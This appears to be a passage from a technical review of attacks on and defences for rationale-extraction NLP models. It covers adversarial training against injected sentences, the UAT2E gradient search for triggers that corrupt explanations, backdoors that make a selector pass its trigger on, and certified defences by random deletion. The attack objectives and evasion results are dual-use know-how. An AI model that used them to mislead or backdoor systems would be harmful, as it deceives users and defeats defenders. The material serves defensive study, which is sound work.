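Earlier work suggests that training with embedding shifts would do little against added sentences. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained BERT this way on SQuAD and tested it with AddSent and AddOneSent. The model scored best on both attacks, but mainly because it also scored better on clean text.

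### Whether the training works against other attacks

A model trained on one attack may learn to recognise only that attack's style. The standard example is Jia and Liang's retrained question-answering model, which failed once the injected sentence moved to the start of the passage and the fake answers changed. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) addressed this problem with AddSentDiverse, which makes training attacks more varied. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), AddSentDiverse places the sentences at random and draws on a larger set of fake answers. Training on this more varied data made models more robust.

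Zhang and colleagues provide the closest test of this training for a rationale model. They trained BERT models on automatically generated SQuAD attacks and tested them on both generated attacks and Jia and Liang's human-corrected ones. All scores are F1.

| Model | Clean text | Generated attack | Attack rewritten by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context, clean training | 86.4 | 48.7 | 62.8 |
| Full-context, one attacked copy | 86.0 | 93.3 | 80.4 |
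| Full-context, ten attacked copies | 82.2 | 95.9 | 78.0 |
| Rationale model, clean training | 86.6 | 47.7 | 62.0 |
| Rationale model, attack labelled | 86.5 | 88.3 | 83.1 |

The full-context model with one attacked copy scores 7.3 points higher on attacked text than on clean text, which should not happen if it merely ignores the attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that the fake answer resembles the real one and so provides a clue to it. If the injected sentence contains "Michigan Vikings", the answer is probably another team, such as the Dallas Cowboys. With ten attacked copies, the model gets better at using this clue but worse on both clean text and rewritten attacks.

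The labelled rationale model relies on the clue much less than the two augmented full-context models do. Its scores on generated and rewritten attacks differ by 5.2 points, compared with 12.9 and 17.9 for the other two. It still scores slightly higher on the generated attack than on clean text, so its selector probably lets a little of the clue through.

The rationale model with clean training scored 62.0 on the rewritten attacks, about the same as the full-context model's 62.8. SQuAD has no human-marked rationales, so this model's selector presumably learned only from the answers, as VIB does. The score agrees with VIB's poor result on SQuAD, although the selector may have kept nearly all the text. The gain in the last row therefore comes from training on labelled attacks and not from the two-stage design alone.

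The rewritten sentences are still made the same way, by altering the question and adding a fake answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this known type of attack and that performance against unknown types is untested. ART's test is more demanding in this respect because ART is never trained on sentences built from the claim or question.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested search retrievers, rerankers (which reorder search results) and reward models (which grade chatbot answers). One test inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and measured how often the model's score for the passage rose. For a reranker built on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, the score rose 21.1% of the time with ordinary training, 20.1% after training with embedding shifts, and 21.8% after training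 on gradient-guided word swaps, but only 0.2% after training on injected text.

Training on injected text didn't protect the reranker against word swaps either, and made it slightly easier to fool with them than the untrained one. Combining the methods worked better, with a rate of 0.3% on injected sentences and clear gains against word swaps, although most word-swap attacks still succeeded eventually. Neither the injection training nor the combination reduced the reranker's average performance on clean text.

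These are not rationale models, and the test sentences, though new to the model, were random sentences from the same sources as the training sentences. The results still make it unlikely that AT-BMC's kind of training would protect a selector from injected sentences, or that ART would protect it from changed words. A designer who expects both kinds of attack should therefore include both in training.

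### Which method to try first and what to hold out

The tester should do the four-way split before any retraining, because ART and attack labels mainly help when the selector keeps injected text. If it does, ART is the best method to try first, since it needs no attack generator and barely reduced performance on clean FEVER text. The tester should also train one model with no inserted sentences and one with inserted sentences but no penalty for selecting them. Comparing these with the ART model shows how much of any gain comes from the penalty and how much from training on longer, interrupted passages.

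If the selector still keeps many crafted sentences after ART, the next step is to add crafted sentences with attack labels to the training data while keeping ART's random sentences. The target mask depends on the selector's purpose. A filter should keep everything except the attack, because that loses the least evidence. A model that must also give a short explanation needs gold rationales as the target and a separate check that its explanation stays stable under attack.

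Injected text sometimes misleads the predictor even when it also receives the evidence. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) suggests a remedy, although it deals with misleading patterns in ordinary text. An extra network picks out parts of the input that push the predictor towards a wrong label, and the predictor is then trained to give every label the same probability when it receives only those parts. A designer could train the predictor in the same way on injected sentences, but this would be a new use of the method and would need separate testing.

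The held-out attacks should differ from the training attacks in construction as well as in wording and position. A good held-out set includes sentences rewritten by people and at least one attack type not used in training, such as misleading sentences about the passage's subject. The tester should finalize the training settings before scoring any model on this set and report the results for each attack type separately.

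Several signs suggest that the selector has learned only the style of the training attack:

- The model scores clearly higher on attacked text than on clean text, as the augmented SQuAD models did.
- Adding more training attacks raises the score on generated attacks but lowers it on rewritten ones.
- The capture rate jumps when the tester changes only the position, the names or the sentence structure.
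- The selector rejects true and relevant sentences that have the same form as the attack.

To check whether the selector reacts to a sentence's form rather than its content, the tester can add "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 1900." to the passage about the football club. The sentence is true and refutes the claim that the club was founded in 2000. If the selector drops it as often as it drops the sentence about Leverkusen, it is probably reacting to form. More varied training attacks may correct this, but the tester then needs a new held-out set, because the old one has influenced the design.

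## Checking the explanation as well as the prediction

The training methods described so far mainly aim to keep predictions correct under attack. But people also use rationale models for their explanations, and injected text can spoil an explanation without changing the prediction.

If the rationale stays the same under attack, the prediction normally does too. But the prediction can also stay the same when the rationale changes, because many rationales lead to the same label. Suppose the selector keeps "very appealing copper reddish color" in the positive beer review. After an attack, it might keep only "appealing", two commas and some injected words. The predictor would probably still choose "positive", but a reader would learn much less about why. The label can stay the same even when the rationale contains no evidence, if the predictor falls back on the more common label or has learned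 to infer the label from punctuation.

A bad explanation harms the people who rely on it. Suppose an editor at a fact-checking site approves each verdict after reading the highlighted evidence. If the verdict is right but the highlighted words are nonsense, the editor has to reread the whole passage, or may reject a correct verdict. Someone who wants to contest the verdict has no stated reason to argue against. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2024 study of explanation robustness, describe the attacker's aim as making users distrust the model, but they didn't test how readers react.

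A wrong answer does further harm when a convincing explanation leads people to trust it. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports a user study with 205 participants in which an AI system gave incorrect recommendations with manipulated explanations. When people relied on the explanation itself, the manipulated versions preserved nearly all the trust that ordinary explanations produced. The effect was strongest where the advice was hard to verify. A language model wrote those explanations as free text, whereas a selector can only quote its input. But if the selector quotes an injected sentence, the reader sees an explanation written by the attacker.

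### How UAT2E searches for a trigger

Zhang and colleagues call their attack UAT2E, for "universal adversarial triggers to attack the explanations". It adapts a 2019 method that searches for triggers that change predictions. UAT2E instead looks for a trigger that changes the rationale as much as possible and the prediction as little as possible:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_z(z_{adv},z_x)-\beta\, D_y(\hat y_{adv},\hat y_x)\big]$$

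Here $a$ is the trigger, $z_x$ and $\hat y_x$ are the rationale and prediction for the original input, and $z_{adv}$ and $\hat y_{adv}$ are those for the input with the trigger in it. $D_z$ measures the difference between the two rationales, and $D_y$ measures the difference between the two predictions. The positive weight $\beta$ sets how much the attacker prioritizes keeping the prediction unchanged. Because the formula averages over inputs, one trigger has to work across the dataset.

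The trigger adds tokens, so the masks before and after the attack have different lengths. UAT2E therefore compares the new mask $m_{adv}$ with a reference mask of the same length. The reference mask depends on the attacker's goal.

One goal is to drive the selector off its former choice. The reference $m^*_{nt}$ is then the original mask with zeros in the trigger's places, and the attacker minimises

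$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[-D_z(m_{adv},m^*_{nt})+\beta\, D_y(\hat y_{adv},\hat y_x)\big]$$

where $D_z$ counts only the original tokens. The other goal is to draw the selector onto the trigger. The reference $m^*_t$ then has ones on the trigger and zeros everywhere else, and the attacker minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_z(m_{adv},m^*_t)+\beta\, D_y(\hat y_{adv},\hat y_x)\big]$$

$D_z$ is the mean squared error between two masks, which for masks of zeros and ones is the share of entries that differ. Suppose a five-word text has the mask (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), the attacker adds two trigger tokens at the end, and the new mask is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). If the attacker wants to move the selector away from its original choice, a larger difference on the original words is better. Three of those five entries have changed, so the difference is 0.6. If the attacker instead wants the selector to choose only the trigger,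 the target mask is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) and the ideal difference from it is zero. Here two of the seven entries differ, which gives 0.29.

An attacker who tries to change which words the selector picks also gains by making the rationale longer. In a 100-word review with ten words selected, dropping all ten raises the difference from the original selection by only 0.1, while adding 30 others raises it by 0.3. This may explain why VIB's rationale changed much less in length than those of other models, since VIB keeps a fixed share of the input at test time. When Zhang and colleagues had VIB sample its mask instead, the length changed more. Fixing the share therefore stops an attacker from making the model select a larger part of the input, although a trigger can still displace genuine evidence from the rationale.

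The search starts from an arbitrary trigger and inserts it into every input. It uses the gradient of the objective to estimate how each trigger token's embedding should move to strengthen the attack. It then tries real tokens near the new position, keeps whichever helps most, and repeats until the trigger stops changing. In a smaller experiment on VIB, this did more damage than trying random tokens, while another common gradient method did about the same as random. A tester who uses a weak search could therefore mistake the search's failure for the model's robustness. Searching on one set of inputs and scoring on another is also safer, because a trigger tuned to the scored inputs may work less well on new ones.

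### Searched triggers and hand-written sentences compared

The clearest results are for beer reviews, where Zhang and colleagues attacked SPECTRA with triggers found by search and with sentences hand-written by Chen and colleagues. All values are percentages, and the gold rationale score uses intersection-over-union.

| Score | Searched triggers | Hand-written sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before → after | 91.67 → 91.13 | 91.07 → 76.92 |
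| Gold rationale score, before → after | 38.56 → 26.94 | 38.30 → 37.04 |
| Attack capture rate | 51.13 | 14.91 |
| Original rationale still selected | 58.48 | 83.29 |
| Gold part of the original rationale still selected | 83.08 | 90.74 |

For the hand-written sentences, the paper also reports differences of 14.75 for accuracy and 3.95 for the gold rationale score, but subtracting the scores gives 14.15 and 1.26. The reported accuracy difference may be larger because the formula counts flips in both directions. The mismatch in the gold rationale score has no obvious explanation.

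The hand-written sentences reduce accuracy far more than the searched triggers, which look harmless by that measure. However, the searched triggers remove 30% of the gold rationale score, while the hand-written sentences remove only about 3%.

The rationale scores exclude reviews whose prediction flipped, which favours the hand-written sentences because they flipped about 15% of predictions. This can't explain the whole gap, because even if the gold rationale score fell to zero on all the flipped reviews, the average over all reviews would be about 31.5 (0.85 × 37.04), still above the 26.94 under searched triggers.

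The comparison is also less fair because the searched triggers add 25 tokens in five places, while a hand-written attack adds one short sentence. Some of the damage to the rationale could come from the amount of added text rather than from the search. A tester can check this by adding the same number of random words in the same places.

The last two rows of the table suggest that the triggers mostly dilute the rationale instead of replacing it. An average beer review in this dataset has 143 tokens, of which annotators marked 18.3%, or about 26. If SPECTRA also selects 18.3%, a gold rationale score of 38.56 means that about 15 of its 26 selected tokens are gold. The triggers lengthen the review to 168 tokens, so the selector may keep about 31. Based on the reported percentages, these would be roughly 12 of the previously selected gold tokens, 3 other previously selected tokens, 13 trigger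 tokens and 3 newly selected review tokens. If none of the newly selected tokens are gold, the gold rationale score would be 27, which matches the reported value, so the assumed selection rate is probably about right.

By this estimate, about two-fifths of the explanation is trigger text, but the explanation still includes most of the evidence. That would help explain why the predictions hold. So a patient reader could find the real reasons, at least in this test.

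Accuracy could also stay steady because the predictor answers "positive" whenever the rationale is confusing. This would work if most of the test reviews are positive, as are all the beer and hotel reviews that the paper prints as examples. Reporting the results separately for positive and negative reviews would show whether this is happening.

### How the attack affected other models

The main experiment covers five models and five datasets. The models are RNP, VIB, SPECTRA, FR and DR. FR's selector and predictor share one encoder, and DR adjusts the selector's learning rate to keep training stable. The datasets are film reviews, FEVER, MultiRC, beer reviews labelled for appearance and hotel reviews labelled for location. Zhang and colleagues trained each model with BERT and with a GRU, a smaller recurrent network, and both with and without gold rationales. They then attacked each version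 once for each attack goal, which makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 200 tests, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

The attacks changed the rationale in all five models. Some selectors shifted towards meaningless tokens such as punctuation, which the paper classes as degeneration. Others shifted towards irrelevant content, such as parts of a beer review that weren't about appearance, which it classes as spurious correlation.

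| Model and dataset | Drift after the attack | Share of affected examples |
|---|---|---|
| RNP, Beer | Meaningless tokens | 57.0% |
| FR, Hotel | Meaningless tokens | 66.6% |
| SPECTRA, FEVER | Meaningless tokens | 60.7% |
| DR, Beer | Irrelevant content | 48.1% |
| RNP, Hotel | Irrelevant content | 68.4% |
| VIB, MultiRC | Irrelevant content | 42.6% |

These shares cover only the examples that the attack affected, so they don't measure how often it succeeded.

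Zhang and colleagues blame weaknesses already in the models, and later work gives some support to this. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* found that training a selector and predictor together can create spurious correlations even when the dataset has none. For example, commas may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the selector happens to keep them more often in positive ones, the predictor can use them as a clue. A trigger might then exploit a correlation that inspecting the dataset would not reveal.

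On the datasets with sentence-level rationales, BERT models matched the gold rationale better than GRU models before the attack. Under attack, they generally lost more points and their rationales grew more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT is more vulnerable, but BERT lost a smaller share of its score because it started higher. They also froze BERT's first ten layers during training, so a fully trained BERT might behave differently. The safest conclusion is that BERT gives no immunity. Rationale supervision doesn't either, and it made the selectors keep more trigger text.

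Zhang and colleagues point out that these scores can't be used to rank the five models. The models choose their masks in different ways, which heavily affects scores such as the change in rationale length. Someone deciding between VIB and SPECTRA would have to test both on their own data with the same selection rule and budget.

### How realistic the attack is

UAT2E assumes white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's internals. Few people who post beer reviews could get that access to a private model.

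The assumption is less restrictive because triggers can transfer between models. Zhang and colleagues found triggers on one model and used them on the others, without any information about the new target. The triggers still disturbed the rationales on beer reviews, film reviews and FEVER, though somewhat less. An attacker could therefore train a substitute model and search for triggers on that. However, all the models in this test used BERT, so the result may not carry over to a target with a different encoder.

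The new targets also selected less of the trigger text. A transferred trigger may therefore change which original words the selector keeps without appearing in the rationale. A low attack capture rate would then be misleading about the model's robustness, so the tester also needs to compare the rationales before and after the trigger is inserted.

Attacks in other fields have worked without access to the model's internals. *Black Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and its Natural Language* (2023) recoloured parts of images to attack a model that explains its classifications in words. Some attacks aimed to change the explanation while keeping the prediction, and others aimed to change the prediction while keeping the explanation similar. An attacker therefore doesn't always need gradients to change one output without substantially changing the other, though this doesn't show that black-box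 attacks would work on text selectors.

When testing a defence, it is sensible to assume that attackers have white-box access, even if real attackers have less. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for systems that retrieve documents before answering, recounts how Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting attacks by optimising against the specific statistic each method used. Later researchers also defeated thirteen more defences. A selector that resists only attackers who know nothing about it may fail against an attacker who has studied it.

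The odd appearance of the triggers is a more serious limitation. They are mostly strings of unrelated words and word fragments, which a human moderator would notice. They also make up about one token in seven in an average beer review. In datasets with sentence-level selection, each of the five trigger groups counts as a separate sentence, so a nine-sentence passage grows to fourteen sentences, more than a third of which are triggers. Adding more groups strengthened the attack and had more effect than lengthening each group.

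Triggers don't have to look so strange, however. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) produced grammatical triggers that greatly reduced the accuracy of a sentiment classifier, which was about 90% without them. That attack targeted only predictions. Requiring grammatical text as well as a stable prediction and a changed rationale would make the attacker's search harder, and it isn't clear how much of UAT2E's effect would remain.

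### Whether training can keep the explanation stable

Describing their joint model, Li and colleagues wrote that robust models lead to better rationales. Zhang and colleagues tested a related idea by training RNP on the altered film reviews and MultiRC passages that Li and colleagues had used, then attacking its rationales. The training did not significantly improve explanation robustness. For the GRU version on film reviews, the attack did more damage after the training than before.

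The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues measured overlap with gold rationales on ordinary text, while Zhang and colleagues measured how much the overlap fell under attack. A selector can choose better evidence on ordinary text and still lose much of that overlap when attacked.

The test also covers only one model, two datasets and one kind of training data. The training data change names, places and numbers but add no text, and the training doesn't penalise changes in the rationale. ART or attack labels could therefore still help, since both directly teach the selector which text to drop. Zhang and colleagues call for defences but don't test one designed to protect the explanation.

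Evidence from other kinds of explanation is mixed. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) reports that training with small embedding shifts and misspelled text made a classifier's explanations more consistent. Those explanations score each word's importance after the classifier has read the whole email, so there is no selector to disrupt. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), a review, notes that adversarial training often makes image models easier to interpret but can make explanations less faithful for other types of data.

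A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of UAT2E and no test of a rationale model's defence against it. The closest follow-up, *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026), tested a model called XSEC on phishing websites, with one attack on its predictions and another on its explanations. Under the attack designed to change the explanation but not the label, XSEC's explanations changed less than those from LIME, a method that explains a trained classifier by varying its input. The paper does not claim that XSEC would resist attackers who adapt to it.

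A defence for rationale models could combine two existing ideas. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* describes a training loop that searches for new triggers after each round and adds them to the next round's training data. For a rationale model, each round could also penalise the selector for keeping trigger tokens and for changing its choice among the original ones:

$$\text{task loss}+\lambda_1\sum_{t\in A} m_{adv,t}+\lambda_2\sum_{t\notin A}\big(m_{adv,t}-m_{x,t}\big)^2$$

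Here $A$ is the set of trigger tokens, $m_{x,t}$ is the original mask's entry for token $t$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two penalties. Nobody appears to have tested this approach. One risk is that the selector learns to keep the same positions in every review, which would be perfectly stable but useless, so any test would also have to track accuracy and gold rationale F1 on clean text.

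The training should also include ordinary injected sentences, because the results of Tamber and colleagues suggest that training only on tokens found by search won't reliably protect against such sentences.

### Using a strange explanation as a warning

If an attack disturbs a model's explanation, that may make the attack detectable. There is some evidence for and against this in work on backdoors, where an attacker tampers with training so that a trigger later makes the model output a label the attacker chose.

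Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdooring Rationalization* that the selector gives some protection against ordinary backdoors. On FEVER with token-level selection, a standard backdoor produced the attacker's label for only 47% of inputs with the trigger. They then designed an attack that also marks the trigger as part of the rationale in the training data, so that the selector learns to pass it on. This raised the success rate to 100%. On inputs without the trigger, the backdoored model had an accuracy of 68.8% and a gold rationale F1 of 42.2, compared with 69.3% and 42.3 for an untampered model. Checking rationales on clean text would therefore not have revealed the backdoor.

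When an input contains the trigger, the same design should put the trigger in the rationale, where a reader might notice it. Automatic detection of odd text was less useful. The attack still had a success rate of at least 93% on FEVER and MultiRC against ONION, a defence that uses a language model to find and remove suspicious words.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, used models' explanations to detect backdoor attacks. They asked 7-billion-parameter language models for a label and a short written reason, then flagged answers whose reason shared unusually little wording with the input. They set the threshold on 256 clean examples, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate. Across five datasets and four common types of backdoor, the detector did better than every other one they compared. It did less well when the attacker had also trained the model to give reasons grounded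 in the input, and a more elaborate version recovered only part of the lost performance.

Wording shared by the rationale and the input isn't a useful warning sign for a rationale-extraction model, because the model takes every word of its rationale from the input, including any trigger. But a tester could adapt two checks from the more elaborate version. One runs the whole model again on the rationale alone, and the other runs it on the input with the rationale removed. If the label changes in the first check or stays the same in the second, the rationale may not be the real basis for the prediction.

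Neither outcome proves an attack. A beer review may praise the colour twice, so removing one phrase can leave the label unchanged even when nothing was injected. The tester needs to measure how often each outcome occurs on clean inputs and flag only unusual cases, as Liu and Zou do. The final test should use an attacker who knows about both checks and searches for triggers that pass them.

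## Getting a guarantee by deleting text at random

The defences described so far have passed particular tests, but a new attack could beat any of them. Filtering protects a prediction only if the selector leaves out the injected text, and nobody can prove in advance that a learned selector will do so for every sentence an attacker might write.

A model can avoid this problem by choosing its text at random. It draws many small subsets of the input's sentences, classifies each subset separately and returns the most common label. The attacker's wording can't affect which sentences the model draws. If the attacker adds only a little text, most subsets contain none of it and get the same label as they would without the attack.

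### Deriving the guarantee

Suppose a review has $n$ original sentences and the attacker adds $m$ more. The model draws $k$ of the $n+m$ sentences, with every combination equally likely. The share of subsets that contain no injected text is

$$q=\binom{n}{k}\Big/\binom{n+m}{k}$$

Let $p$ be the share of the original review's subsets that vote for the correct label. The attacked review's clean subsets are identical to the original review's subsets, so they give the correct label a share $pq$ of all votes. In the worst case, all remaining votes go to the wrong label. With two labels, the correct one still wins if $pq > 1/2$.

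A ten-sentence review has 45 two-sentence subsets. One injected sentence raises the total to 55, so $q$ is 45/55, or 0.818, and the prediction is safe if $p$ is above 61.1%. Three injected sentences lower $q$ to 0.577 and raise the threshold for $p$ to 86.7%. With four, $q$ is 0.495, so the clean subsets can lose the vote even if they all agree, and no guarantee is possible.

The next table gives the value that $p$ must exceed for other subset sizes.

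| Sentences per subset | 1 injected | 2 injected | 3 injected | 4 injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 73.3% | 86.7% | No guarantee |
| 3 | 68.8% | 91.7% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 5 | 91.7% | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Smaller subsets tolerate longer attacks, but they also give the classifier less to work with. This matters most when all the evidence is in one sentence, as in the Silver Surfer passage. Only 20% of two-sentence subsets contain a given sentence out of ten. If the other 80% split their votes evenly, $p$ is 60%, just short of the 61.1% needed to withstand one injected sentence. Changing the subset size doesn't help, because under the same conditions

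$$pq=\frac12\Big[1-\frac{k(k-1)}{n(n+1)}\Big]$$

which is never above one half. Random deletion therefore suits tasks where the evidence runs through the whole text, such as a film review that praises the film repeatedly. For a claim that depends on one sentence, a learned selector at least has a chance of finding it.

### What the guarantee assumes

The model must sample sentences uniformly, regardless of their content. If it favoured sentences with high relevance scores, an attacker could write one that scores well and appears in most of the subsets. Unequal weights are acceptable if the attacker's share of the total weight has a known limit. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) samples retrieved documents this way, and its guarantee depends on the total weight of the malicious ones.

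The drawn sentences must also stay in their original order, with nothing marking where the others were dropped. Otherwise, a subset of the attacked review with no injected text would differ from the matching subset of the original and might get a different vote. Replacing dropped sentences with mask tokens breaks this condition, because an injected sentence adds a mask even when the model drops it.

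The calculation counts every subset containing injected text as a vote for the wrong label. This is pessimistic, since many of these subsets will still produce the right label, but it makes the guarantee hold however the injected text is worded. The guarantee doesn't cover text injected into a claim or question that accompanies every subset.

With 55 subsets, a method can count every vote. But there are more than $10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 words from 100, so word-level methods sample the subsets and calculate a lower confidence bound on the vote share. The guarantee then holds with a stated probability, such as 95%.

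### Checking a text that may already contain an attack

In use, the model receives the text after any attack, so it can't measure $p$. It can measure $v$, the share of the received text's subsets that vote for the winning label. Contaminated subsets supply at most $1-q$ of these votes, so clean subsets supply at least $v-(1-q)$. This is a majority of the clean votes if

$$v>1-\frac q2$$

$v$ must exceed 59.1% for a received text of 11 sentences if one may be injected, and 75.3% for a received text of 14 sentences if four may be injected. Four injected sentences can still flip the label, but the flipped label can never pass this check. An operator who sends every result that fails it to a person would therefore catch the attack, but would also send some harmless texts with divided votes for review.

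### Deleting words at a varying rate

Most published work deletes words instead of sentences. *RS-Del* (2023) drops each element of a sequence independently with a fixed probability, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extends this from two-class malware detection to text classification with any number of classes. If the model deletes each word with probability 0.9, it removes all $r$ injected words with probability $0.9^r$, which replaces $q$. This is 0.531 for six words and 0.478 for seven, so with two labels the model can't guarantee in advance that it will withstand more than six.

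The method also covers an attacker who deletes or replaces words. When 97% of the votes on a received text agree, the guarantee holds for up to 26 edits if the attacker can only insert words, but for only six if the attacker can also delete and replace them. The difference is large because the words the attacker removed could have decided the original vote.

A fixed deletion rate doesn't suit texts of different lengths, because a long review can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be clear. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the rate with length. On IMDB film reviews, its main version deletes 90% of an average 231-word review and 95% of a 460-word one, which leaves about 23 words in both cases. It never deletes less than 90%. A variant, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses training data to choose how many words to keep in each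 group.

The proof is harder because injected words also change the deletion rate. AdaptDel considers every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a given total, and calculates the worst vote that any classifier consistent with the observed votes could produce. The text's certified radius is the largest total for which even the worst vote leaves the prediction unchanged. Each of the table's last three columns gives accuracy on clean text, then the mean certified radius in words.

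| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Fixed 90% deletion (CERT-ED) | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five classes | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

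The paper's main table labels the IMDB and SpamAssassin rows wrongly, but a second table makes clear which is which.

AdaptDel's mean radius is 14% to 32% larger than fixed deletion's. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the radius on emails and news, but much of that gain probably comes from deleting more words. When Huang and colleagues raised AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate to 95%, its mean radius on emails reached 11.58 with an accuracy of 97.7%, nearly matching AdaptDel+ without calibrating by length.

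These radii are small compared with the lengths of the attacks in earlier sections. "The tea looks horrible." has four words, which is more than the mean radius on film reviews. The sentence about the NBC division of Central Park has ten. The mean radius is at least ten for AdaptDel+ on emails and news, and for AdaptDel with the 95% minimum on emails, but it is below ten for both methods on both sets of reviews.

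### Certified and measured robustness

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts whose predicted label is correct and guaranteed not to change under any attack of a given size. It can be far lower than ordinary accuracy. With fixed 90% deletion on SpamAssassin, ordinary accuracy is 97.8%, but the median radius is six words, so certified accuracy falls to roughly half somewhere beyond six edits. On Yelp, the median review has no guarantee against even one edit.

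All the attack results in earlier sections measure how a model did against the attacks that researchers tried, so a stronger attack could lower those scores. Certified accuracy is a minimum for every attack within the stated size, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

Huang and colleagues also measured AdaptDel's accuracy on 200 texts per dataset, using 100 random subsets for each prediction. On film reviews, its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 66.0% under BAE-I and from 89.0% to 66.5% under CLARE, two attacks that can insert words. FreeLB, an adversarial training method with no guarantee, lost similar amounts but started higher, falling from 94.0% to 73.0% under BAE-I and to 73.5% under CLARE. Against TextFooler, which replaces words, FreeLB fell to 10.0% and AdaptDel only to 48.5%.

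AdaptDel did about as well as fixed deletion in these tests, so its larger guarantee didn't bring a measurable gain against existing attacks.

### What becomes of the explanation

A voting model has no single rationale, because each subset contributes to the result. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, turn the votes into an explanation by scoring each word. If an input has $d$ words and $\hat y$ is the winning label, the score of word $i$ is

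$$\alpha_i=\frac1d\Pr\big(\text{subset votes for }\hat y \mid \text{subset contains word } i\big)$$

The scores add up to the winning label's share of the vote. Calculating them reuses votes already collected, so it needs no further model calls and takes only 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per text.

The same formula works for sentences. Suppose an attacker adds four sentences to a ten-sentence review, every pair containing an injected sentence votes "negative", and every other pair votes "positive". "Negative" wins with 46 of 91 votes. Each injected sentence appears in 13 pairs, all of which vote "negative", so its score is 1/14, or 0.071. Each original sentence also appears in 13 pairs, but only four of them vote "negative", so its score is 0.022. The four injected sentences therefore rank highest.

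Wang and Jia's certificate depends on this effect. If an attacker flips the label by changing up to $T$ words, a minimum number of the changed words must appear among the $e$ highest-scoring words. So the certificate covers attacks that change the prediction and try to hide the cause. It doesn't cover UAT2E, which changes the explanation while keeping the prediction. The theorem also assumes that the number of words stays fixed, so it applies to replaced words but not inserted ones.

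For text, the certified share of changed words rises as the list gets longer and falls as the attacker changes more words. The paper also tests images, treating small patches as features and listing the top 5%. On ImageNette, the certificate guarantees that the list includes on average 96% of changed patches if the attacker changes one patch, and 84% if they change five.

Wang and Jia did test inserted words, but without a guarantee. They planted a backdoor during training and then inserted the trigger "cf" three times in each test text. The attack succeeded on 92% to 100% of texts, which is unsurprising because the model dropped 80% of words. With three inserted words, only about half the subsets contain no trigger ($0.8^3 = 0.512$), so the original prediction may lose the vote even if nearly all of those subsets support it. When the attack succeeded, the five highest-scoring words included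 89% to 98% of the triggers, depending on the dataset.

On unattacked film reviews, removing the top-scoring 10% of words changed the label 60% of the time, compared with 30% for Shapley values, a standard scoring method. To save computation, Wang and Jia calculated the Shapley values for the underlying classifier instead of the whole vote, which puts Shapley values at a disadvantage.

Voting can also limit how much an attack reorders the original sentences in the explanation. With subsets of two, one injected sentence shares exactly one subset with each original sentence. If the winning label stays the same, each original sentence's count of winning votes can rise by at most one. Two original sentences whose counts differ by at least two therefore keep their order. The injected sentence could still rank first. Wang and Jia use a similar limit in their proof but don't develop it into a guarantee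 of explanation robustness.

### Choosing between random deletion and a learned selector

The table compares AdaptDel with VIB, the learned selector that did best in the 2022 experiments. The studies have no datasets in common, so their accuracy figures can't show which method is more accurate.

| | VIB | AdaptDel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy compared with an ordinary classifier | From equal on Beer to 10.1 points lower on SQuAD (F1) | From 0.3 points lower on emails to 12.3 lower on Yelp |
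| Model calls per text | 2 | 1,000 to predict and 4,000 more for the guarantee |
| Length of attack tolerated | No guaranteed length | Mean radius of 1.0 to 6.3 words |
| Explanation | A short extract, which is all the predictor receives | No single extract, but word scores are possible |

The 5,000 calls take AdaptDel between 2.1 and 4.1 seconds per text on an A100 graphics processor. Deleting larger units, such as whole sentences, reduces the computation. An 11-sentence review has only 55 two-sentence subsets, so a model can classify them all and needs no confidence bound. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) puts the computational overhead of random-deletion and related methods at over 100 times. Its method instead processes each retrieved passage separately and combines the answers.

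VIB's explanation is easier to check because the predictor used only that text. With 90% deletion and 1,000 subsets, each word in a review appears in about 100 subsets, so words outside a top-five list can still affect the result. The legal experts' difficulties with fragments suggest that a list of scattered words may also be hard to follow.

Random deletion is the better choice when an operator needs a worst-case guarantee, expects short insertions and has texts that repeat their evidence many times. Current word-deletion methods are unlikely to offer any guarantee against a ten-word sentence added to a fact-checking passage. A selector trained with ART is more promising in that case, though the evidence for it is only experimental.

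## Putting an extractor in front of a large language model

Many systems built on large language models now have the same two stages as a rationale-extraction model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine finds passages relevant to a user's question, and a language model uses them to answer it. Some designers add an extractor between the two that passes only the most useful sentences to the language model. The extractor acts as the selector, and the language model acts as the predictor.

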